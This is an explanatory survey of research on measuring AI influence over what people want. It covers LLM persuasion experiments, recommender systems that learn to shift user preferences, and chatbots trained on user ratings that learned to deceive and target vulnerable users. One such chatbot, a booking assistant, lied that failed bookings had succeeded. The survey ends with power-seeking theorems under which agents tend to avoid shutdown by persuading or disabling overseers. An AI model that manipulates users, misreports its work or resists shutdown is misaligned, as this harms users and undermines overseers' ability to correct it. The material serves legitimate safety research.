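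The model also gives the receiver no way to bargain. But the judge does no better by following the signal than by ignoring it, so the judge could threaten to ignore anything short of full disclosure and lose nothing by carrying out the threat. If the prosecutor believed the threat, full disclosure would be the prosecutor's best choice. The judge would then convict 30% of defendants, and every verdict would be correct.

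All these extensions keep the receiver's desires fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out any effect of the sender on the receiver's payoffs. Even in their variant where the sender doesn't know the receiver's desires, no message can change them. The robot can therefore persuade the student that hospital work is miserable, but not that a life of prayer is worth more than a medical career.

### Language models as senders and receivers

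Several groups have used the theory to test large language models. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models play the prosecutor and judge in plain language, with the same prior of 0.3. The prosecutor chose how to present existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. An algorithm revised the instructions given to both sides, and after ten rounds neither side could gain more than about 0.1 by changing its strategy.

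As the theory predicts, the prosecutor learned to describe guilty defendants, and some innocent ones, as guilty. Removing the commitment should in theory have eliminated the prosecutor's influence, but it made little difference to how often the prosecutor lied. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender's need for a reputation can replace commitment. When the same two players met repeatedly, the judge could punish excessive lying, and the prosecutor ended up lying fairly rarely.

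*Information Bargaining* (2025) followed up the idea that the sender and receiver are bargaining. It first tested five models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to those answers to be used further. Experiments with these two models supported the view that the sender's advantage comes from both having private information and making the first proposal.

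*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) scores persuasive ability directly, using 475 debate topics from four collections of human arguments. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A second model then argued for the claim, in one message or over three rounds, and its score was the average change in the first model's rating.

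| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Cheng and You also raised the three-round score of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.21 to 0.38 by training it with rewards for successful persuasion.

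The scores probably don't measure Bayesian persuasion. If the receiver's stated position rose in proportion to its belief, and its prior was accurate, Bayes' rule would keep the average position where it started and every sender would score zero. A gain of 1.27 points must come from inaccurate priors, receivers that don't update correctly, or jumps between categories, like the judge's switch to conviction. The choice of receiver also matters a great deal. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48. Cheng and You had 45 people check 149 conversations. These reviewers found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable in direction and size, but that is a looser standard than Bayes' rule.

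Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested receivers more directly, using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Models acting as the court saw the evidence in three instalments, with either the most or the least incriminating evidence first. They convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards early evidence. The comparison is fair only after the last instalment, because until then the two orderings have revealed different evidence, from which a perfect Bayesian would also draw different conclusions.

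The same group trained three small models as receivers that follow specified updating formulas, including biased ones, and cut their average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. Small models trained as prosecutors against a mixture of these receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than prosecutors trained only against Bayesian receivers. This fits the table of judges, where the best signal depends on the judge's bias.

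In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader cannot make a binding commitment, so it describes one instead. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance they are lying about it. The persuader chooses this percentage to make acceptance as likely as possible, then works through the calculation for the receiver. Over 1,000 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader and receivers that had been told about the theory, this succeeded 98% of the time. Conventional rhetoric succeeded 38% of the time and a simple appeal 21%.

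Nothing holds the persuader to the percentages it announces, so a rational receiver would have little reason to believe them. He and colleagues also tested what the mathematics contributed, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both persuader and receiver. Messages with correct calculations persuaded informed receivers 80% of the time, compared with 56% for incorrect calculations and 75% for calculations that looked the same but had no bearing on the decision. Most of the advantage of correct over incorrect mathematics may therefore come from the appearance of rigour. In a separate test, some of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages said the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they hadn't checked them.

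In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) apply related ideas outside the laboratory, with AI shopping agents as the receivers. They analysed more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy, using GPT-5-mini to decide which products an agent would select. They then measured how many bits of information a listing's text gave another language model about that decision. This amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible rise, while a study with human readers found little or no change. This suggests that sellers' text has adapted to AI readers, deliberately or not. It doesn't show that any seller gained power over those readers, because a listing can become more informative by making a rejection easier to predict.

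None of these scores distinguishes a change in the receiver's beliefs from a change in its desires. Cheng and You acknowledge that language can shape either, and a move from 3 to 5 on their scale would look the same whichever one changed.

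## Measuring shifts in what people want

A robot that persuades the student to enter a monastery may change only what the student cares about, without changing any of the student's beliefs about hospital work. To count this influence, a measure has to compare what people want after it with what they would have wanted without it. The comparison doesn't depend on a payoff for the influencer or a list of rooms, so influence over the student counts as much as influence over the overseer.

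### Influence as a departure from inaction

Carroll and colleagues define influence this way within the DR-MDP, their model in which a person's goal state θ can change. They add an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI system does nothing at every step. The person's goals may still change, and the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … make up what they call the natural evolution of the person's reward function. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

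P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This gives a yes or a no. A modeller who wants a number can take the distance between the two distributions. Suppose the student would still want to be a doctor at the end of the year with probability 0.9 if the robot kept quiet, and 0.2 if it argued for the monastery. One standard distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. If the student acts on those wants, Dahl's M is also 0.7. (The arithmetic about the building and the judge in this section comes from no published source.)

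Comparing what a person wants now with what they would have wanted if the robot had done nothing can give a different answer from comparing it with what they wanted at the start. For example, a student who was about to lose interest in medicine might stay interested only because the robot keeps praising doctors. At the end of the year the student wants the same thing as at the start, so only the comparison with inaction detects the robot's influence.

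### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, built a similar comparison for companies. They wanted to help competition regulators assess an online platform without first having to define the market it competes in. Let z(u) be the data that describe person u now, and let z_f(u) be the data that person would produce if the firm switched to algorithm f. The firm's performative power over a population U is

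P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over the people u in U

F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy, dist is a chosen measure of difference, and "sup" is the largest value. Like POWER and empowerment, P depends on what the firm could do, not only what it does, but P measures changes in other people. If z(u) is the probability that someone does a particular thing, and dist is the absolute difference, then P is the size of Dahl's M, averaged over the population, for the algorithm that changes people most.

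Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single algorithm gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues take theirs from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an ad in the top slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, compared with an average of about 0.023 in the second slot. If one person's ads don't affect another person's clicks, the search engine's performative power is at least 0.0048, or 21% of the clicks in the second slot. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) adds that an investigator can use the measure in advance, to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause some change, or afterwards, to quantify the effect of its conduct.

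However, clicks are behaviour, and behaviour can change when wants don't. Someone who clicks on the top ad instead of the second one probably wants the same pair of shoes as before. P measures influence over wants only if z(u) records wants, which somebody has to infer.

Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by changing people. A firm that predicts its users' behaviour can fit its predictions to people as they are, which Hardt and colleagues call learning, or choose predictions that make people easier to predict, which they call steering. They prove that

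loss from learning alone ≤ loss from the best steering + 4LP

where L is the fastest rate at which the firm's prediction loss can change as a person's data change. When P is close to zero, a firm has little reason to steer. Their market model suggests what keeps P low. It falls when people have good alternatives to the service, and when two firms offer perfect substitutes it drops to zero in equilibrium. The ability to tailor decisions to each person raises P to its maximum.

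### Hidden incentives to change the users

An algorithm might never learn to change people, even if the firm using it would gain from the change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when algorithms do learn this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Suppose a recommender system, which chooses what to show people, is scored on how well it predicts their clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away people whose interests are hard to guess. Driving people away changes the average user without changing what anyone wants.

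Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. They designed two small "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal a hidden incentive.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is certain to be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the next round easier to predict.

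The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, which was meant to make the learner maximize only the current round's reward and therefore defect.

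Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers exposed the incentive when they added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate had made its own next round easier, so it was more likely to be copied. The scoring rule and the zero discount rate had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

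Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can also fail without an outer layer. With a discount rate of zero, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up reward now to make the next round easier leaves the benefit to another learner. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with a small population and the shortest interval. Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed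 users' interests more. The additional change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

Context swapping aims to remove the system's incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than giving the system an incentive to keep people as they are, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

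### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw a related distinction for recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise long-run reward. They call user tampering "learnable" for such a system if the system has an instrumental goal of changing the user's hidden preferences. This requires that its recommendations can affect those preferences and that some change in them would raise its reward.

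A particular trained system "exploits" user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Here π is the policy the system learned, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This definition compares two policies, whereas Carroll and colleagues compare two ways a person's goals could develop. The policy comparison covers a system that behaves differently because its recommendations can change users' preferences, even if it changes them only slightly, but not a system that changes them only as an accidental side effect.

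Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A recommender showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for every click. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, seeing an article from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This effect was loosely based on research into polarisation on social media.

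A recommender can therefore give up clicks now to get more later. Suppose showing a left-wing user a right-wing article raises their click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 42%. The right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would have, but each later left-wing article gets 0.02 more. The recommender makes up the loss after 15 left-wing articles.

Q-learning found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change, it recommended what the user already liked. It also used the three-stage strategy on partisan users who were not in its training.

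Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is evidence that a standard algorithm will find such an effect, not that real users respond this way. More surprisingly, a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the source that had done best, earned about as much reward as the learned policy. Yet the learned policy converged on tampering every time they retrained it. A measure of the influencer's gain, like the one from Bayesian persuasion, could therefore be close to zero for a system that substantially changes what its users want.

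### Why longer horizons can make influence optimal

In the article example, the later gains take 15 steps to outweigh the sacrifice, so a recommender that planned only ten steps ahead would not make it. Carroll and colleagues (in the DR-MDP paper) prove a general version. Suppose a person has two possible goal states, one action switches them permanently from the original to the altered state, and nothing in the model is random. Let r₁ be the long-run average reward per step that the system can earn after the switch, judged by the person's altered goals. Let r₀ be the best average it can earn without ever making the switch, judged by their original goals. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises total reward will change the person's goals. This assumes the system scores each step by the person's goals at the time, as a recommender does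 when it counts clicks.

The switch loses C once and then gains r₁ − r₀ per step, so influence yields a net gain once the horizon is longer than about C/(r₁ − r₀). Some horizon is long enough even if the altered goals are only slightly better. The theorem is therefore broad but not very informative about any particular system, since the horizon it requires could be three steps or three million.

Three steps are enough for Bob, the user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100, so the running total is −100, then 0, then 100. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his original views if the system stops, but the same reasoning applies.

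A short horizon does not guarantee safety either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases engagement immediately but later makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for that loss of trust. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

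### Estimating and penalising the shift

If no horizon is safe, a designer could estimate how much a recommender would change people before releasing it, and train it to change them less. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do both. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ, and each item of content as a matching list xₜ. The value the user gets from an item is the product xₜ·uₜ, which is large when the two lists line up. The shift that a recommender π induces is

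D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summed over time steps t

D compares how much the user values the items xₜ, which they chose under π, with how much they would have valued the same items with "safe" preferences. The two candidates for safe preferences are those the user had at the start and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked content at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

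The penalised recommender maximises

E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ]

so it also has to please the user's former self and the self they would have become without it. With equal weights on all three terms, as in the experiments, this is the same as subtracting a third of each shift from the engagement and then multiplying by three.

Preferences in the simulation were points on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, but users near 80 and 270 degrees were more predictable, so a recommender had an incentive to move preferences there. The table shows total engagement and the two shifts, which are calculated from the published results by subtraction.

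| Recommender | Engagement | Shift from initial preferences | Shift from random-recommender preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement and changed users' preferences the most. The penalty almost eliminated the shift but also cut engagement by about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. D is negative for one recommender, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense. That recommender's users would have valued their chosen items more with their original preferences. D can also be zero after a large change in preferences, if the change doesn't affect how much the user values the items they chose.

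With real users, a designer can't observe preferences and has to infer them from choices. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 records of simulated users' choices, giving it the formula that links preferences to choices but not how preferences change. The model ranked recommenders correctly, but it estimated the shifts caused by the worst one, the far-sighted recommender, at about 4.3 and 3.5, around half the true values. A recommender trained against this model with the penalty still did well on the true simulated users. The method is therefore better for choosing between recommenders than for certifying that one has little influence.

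### Language models that learn from users' ratings

These studies all used simple simulated recommenders. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots instead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, to get more thumbs-up ratings and fewer thumbs-down. The conversations started from 128,000 prompts and covered therapy, booking tickets, advice about risky behaviour and political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings for the advice about risky behaviour.

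Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The booking assistant lied that a failed booking had succeeded. The advice chatbot made simulated users much more likely to try things like smoking by leaving out the dangers. The political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, behaved similarly.

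In another experiment with the therapy chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else appropriately. Averaging over a population can hide this kind of targeting. If a chatbot completely changes what 2% of its users want and leaves the others alone, the average distance is 0.02, the same as if it had changed what every user wants by a barely noticeable amount. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the targeting either.

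Williams and colleagues found that the obvious remedies only partly helped. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

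They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the horizon theorem. The harm at a horizon of one supports the point that short horizons aren't safe.

A measure of shifts in what people want would miss much of this behaviour. The political chatbot agrees with opinions its users already hold, and the booking assistant deceives people about a fact. Only the advice chatbot clearly moves people who were undecided. The ratings came from language models instructed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns if some users are exploitable, but not how many are. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

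### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

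A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation in which someone asks the assistant to settle whether they are a good person could distort their value judgments, whether or not it does. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, and the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that humans had flagged as moderate or severe.

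| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that beliefs were in fact distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions were in fact distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgments were in fact distorted | none detected |

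Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

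The row about value judgments comes closest to measuring what people want, but the absence of detected cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers counted a distortion only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as an expression of regret. People whose values have changed may not regret the change, and those who do may never tell the assistant. The researchers also treat their figures for beliefs and actions as probable lower bounds.

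The most common way of distorting beliefs was to confirm what the user already thought, including delusions of persecution. The user may then hold the same belief before and after the conversation, so a measure of distance from the starting point could miss the distortion. A comparison with inaction would count it if the user would otherwise have given up the belief. The study has no such comparison because it observed only people who were using the assistant.

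The study does lend some support to the simulated chatbot experiments. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got thumbs-up ratings more often than average, so training on such ratings could reward the behaviour. The share of rated conversations with this potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and say the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study also predates the assistants that Anthropic released in 2026, so its rates may not apply to them.

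### What a distance leaves out

A distance between goal states, like any score calculated from the DR-MDP, is the same for Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories as for Diana's to regular exercise. Distances can even rank honest influence above dishonest influence. The prosecutor's best investigation moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60% of cases and to 0 in the rest, an average movement of 0.24. An investigation that always revealed the truth would move it to 1 or 0, an average movement of 0.42, but only this investigation would make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

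Hardt and colleagues accept this limit. They treat performative power as a sign of potential harm and say that showing actual harm takes further argument. Sharma and colleagues judge each change against the person's own values, which gives their measure a direction but requires them to find out what those values are.

A distance also doesn't show who lost power. The robot moves the overseer's goals exactly as far by turning a permissive overseer into a zealot for room A as by turning a zealot permissive. But the first change locks out a colleague who works in room B, and the second lets the colleague back in. The overseer holds all the keys throughout. To say who is better or worse off, the modeller has to look again at what each person can do and choose a goal by which to judge it.

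Measured influence can depend as much on the comparison case as on the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. A random recommender still shows people things, and an overseer who expects the robot to report faults will learn something from its silence. Suppose the overseer is 20% likely to favour opening room C today. If the robot stayed silent, they would be 60% likely to favour it next month, and a rival company's robot would have raised the likelihood to 90%. If the likelihood next month is also 60% with the robot's messages, its influence is 0.4 compared with today, 0 compared with silence and 0.3 compared with the rival. Someone deciding whether to remove the robot needs the comparison with silence, while someone choosing between the two robots needs the comparison with the rival.

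## What power-seeking theorems say when human preferences are part of the state

A measure of how far a robot could change what its overseer wants doesn't show whether the robot would have a reason to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues make a version of this idea precise by counting the goals for which an action is best. The theorems hold for any finite MDP that meets their conditions, including one whose states record what an overseer wants, but they don't treat human preferences differently from other parts of the state.

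### How the theorems count goals

Suppose the overseer means to switch the robot off for good this evening. If the robot stays silent, that is what happens. If it persuades the overseer to leave it running, all three doors open and it can settle in room A, B or C. There are then four possible final states: "off, and the overseer wants it off", and one for each room in which the overseer wants the robot running. (The calculations about the building in this section come from no published source.)

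If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, the time it takes to reach a state doesn't matter. Suppose "off" has a reward of 10 and the three rooms have rewards of 6, 3 and 0, so that silence is the robot's best choice. Permuting these rewards among the four states gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 reward functions, which form the orbit of the original one. "Off" gets the 10 in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so persuasion is the best choice for 3/4 of the orbit.

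Swapping rewards gives the same result without listing all 24. If a reward function makes silence best, exchanging its rewards for "off" and room A makes persuasion best. Exchanging "off" with B or with C does the same. So each reward function that makes silence best has three partners that make persuasion best, and no two reward functions that make silence best share a partner.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote within the orbit. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first action is better under at least as many members as the second is. This is demanding because it has to hold in the orbit of every reward function, including the one the designers chose. It is less demanding in that each permutation gets one vote, however unlikely anyone is to build a robot with that goal, as Turner and colleagues point out.

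Their main theorem compares sets of final patterns. A final pattern is the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run, such as all of it in room A. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to include the best pattern. So these agents tend not to end up in any one final state when others are available. Shutdown is usually modelled as a single final state, so they tend to avoid it.

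The share is the same if we draw the goal at random. With independent, uniform rewards, each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so persuasion is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

### The conditions, and a case where persuasion is a detour

One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in the second set into a pattern in the first. Swapping "off" with "A" does this here, but people's moods can prevent it. Suppose an overseer who has let the robot run is cheerful half the time and anxious the other half, whichever room the robot is in. Settling in A now divides the robot's time between two states, and no swap can turn "off all the time" into a half-and-half pattern, so the theorem no longer applies. If all seven states have independent uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favour persuasion falls from 75% to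 67.5%, because the average of two rewards is less often very high than a single reward is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

The theorem also requires disjoint supports, meaning that the patterns being compared must share no states with any other pattern that could be best. Otherwise a swap could also improve a rival option. Suppose there is also a job that splits the robot's time equally between room A and a workshop, and the rewards are 10 for "off", 12 for the workshop and 0 for each room. The job averages 6, so "off" is best. After we swap the rewards for "off" and A, settling in A is worth 10, but the job is worth 11. Settling in a room is still not the best choice, so the proof fails.

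Even when both conditions hold, the theorem predicts where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. An action can also increase POWER and still be wrong for most goals. Suppose A and B are already open, and persuading a caretaker to open C takes one step. Persuasion raises the robot's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. But if the robot earns nothing in the lobby and is very patient but still prefers earlier rewards, persuasion is worth the step only when C is the best room, which is true for 1/3 of reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an abstract example with the same numbers. Their results are more informative about forks, where each choice rules out the outcomes of the other, as in the shutdown case.

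### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its results apply to any decision-maker that is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another. Roughly, whenever the settings of such a decision-maker lead it to choose from the first set, some permutation of those settings leads it to choose from the second. If there are n such permutations, and they never produce the same result twice, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit leads to the second set at least as often as to the first. The shutdown case has n = 3, which gives the 3/4, whereas the earlier theorem guarantees only a half.

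The generalisation covers agents that choose at random among good-enough options, and even agents that minimise their reward. It excludes a robot that stays silent regardless of its settings.

It can also apply to the training process that produces an agent. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most of the treasure lies outside the first room. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave that room, so changing its rewards can't retarget it to the treasure elsewhere. They expect Go-Explore, which explores better, to be much more retargetable. Similarly, a robot that can't learn to write a convincing message will stay silent whatever rewards it receives. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, robots would tend to persuade once they became able to, even if the kinds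 of goals they have stayed the same.

### Vetoes, zealots and open minds

The table applies the same counting to other choices in the building. In the middle column, rewards depend on both the physical outcome and what the overseer wants, and each combination's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. In the last column, rewards depend only on whether the robot is off or in a particular room.

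| The robot's choice | Share in favour, if wants can matter | Share in favour, if only physical outcomes matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade an overseer who would otherwise switch it off | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Persuade that overseer instead of disabling the off switch | 1/2 | 0 (all indifferent) |
| Turn a permissive overseer into a zealot for room A | 1/4 | 0 (1/3 indifferent) |
| Leave the overseer open to k opinions instead of fixing one now | k/(k + 1) | 0 (all indifferent) |

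The result in the first row is the most robust, because most goals favour removing the overseer's veto whether or not the robot cares what the overseer thinks. But the second row shows that this is a tendency to avoid shutdown, not a preference for persuasion over force. Disabling the switch, like picking the locks, gets the robot the same three rooms as persuading the overseer.

Turning the overseer into a zealot who insists on A reduces the number of final states the robot can reach from three to one. If reward can depend on what the overseer wants, doing so is still best for the 1/4 of reward functions that rank "in A, with an overseer who insists on A" highest. It is never better than leaving the overseer alone if reward depends only on location.

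The last row again compares an overseer whose opinion is fixed now with one who can later settle on any of k opinions. All three rooms stay open either way, so the first option leaves three final states and the second leaves 3k. If those three states are counted separately from the 3k, choosing the persuadable overseer is optimal for 3k/(3k + 3) = k/(k + 1) of reward functions, which is 2/3 for two opinions and 9/10 for nine.

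Suppose the overseer's present opinion is one of the nine. It is part of the best final state for only 1/9 of reward functions, so under the other 8/9 the robot would still change it eventually. The theorems therefore imply that the robot will tend to keep people changeable and then, for most goals, change them, but not that it will install any particular desire.

### Swapping a lamp for a wish

The prediction about open minds depends on which permutations we allow. Turner and Tadepalli require each permuted setting to belong to the set of settings under consideration. If that set contains only rewards for physical outcomes, we can exchange the rewards for "off" and "in A", but not those for "in A, opinion fixed" and "in B, opinion open", because the second exchange can give different rewards to the same physical outcome. The theorem then implies nothing about open minds.

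It is debatable whether the wider set is reasonable. If a robot is rewarded when a lamp is on, one permutation instead rewards it when a person wants freedom. A designer who can reward a robot for turning on a lamp could easily reward it for turning on a heater. But to reward it for what a person wants, the designer would need a way to detect that desire, which most parcel-fetching robots lack.

The lamp and the wish also respond differently to what the robot does. If the robot can turn the lamp on every time but can instil the wish only 90% of the time, no swap of states turns one option into the other, so the copy condition fails whatever goals designers might choose.

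Swaps between states of mind are easier to defend. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, they rewarded approval, which is closer to a state of mind than to a physical outcome. With a different rating question, they might have rewarded agreement or dependence instead. For systems like these, it is reasonable to include rewards that depend on what people want, although some permutations would still be far less likely than others.

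Turner and Tadepalli also consider a more realistic kind of permutation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a designer would probably make the reward a weighted sum of the items collected, rather than choose a separate reward for every possible screen, so they exchange the weights on items such as a key and a sword. In the building, we could give weights to a few features, such as the lamp and the wish for freedom. This stops irrelevant details of the overseer's mind from adding votes, but someone has to choose the features. If the list omits the wish for freedom, the results are again those in the last column of the table.

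### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems give little support to the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. An agent acts on the goal it has, even if most permutations of that goal would favour something else. The number of such permutations matters only if designers could easily have produced one of them by mistake, and Thorstad says this needs a separate argument.

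In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of them. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Tarsney argues more modestly that if a tendency is common among possible goals, and alignment is difficult, designers should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have removed it.

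Adding preferences to the state strengthens the first reply. If the overseer was permissive throughout the robot's training, the rewards indicate what the robot should do with a permissive overseer, but they are consistent with any attitude towards creating a zealot. Training also rarely includes a direct record of what people want. However, this shows only that many goals fit the evidence. A robot might still be much more likely to learn a simple goal, such as fetching parcels, than one about the overseer's opinions.

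Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how shutdown is described. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but this abandons the method of counting states. If the defender instead accepts the result, designers could avoid the threat by building a Dreamland.

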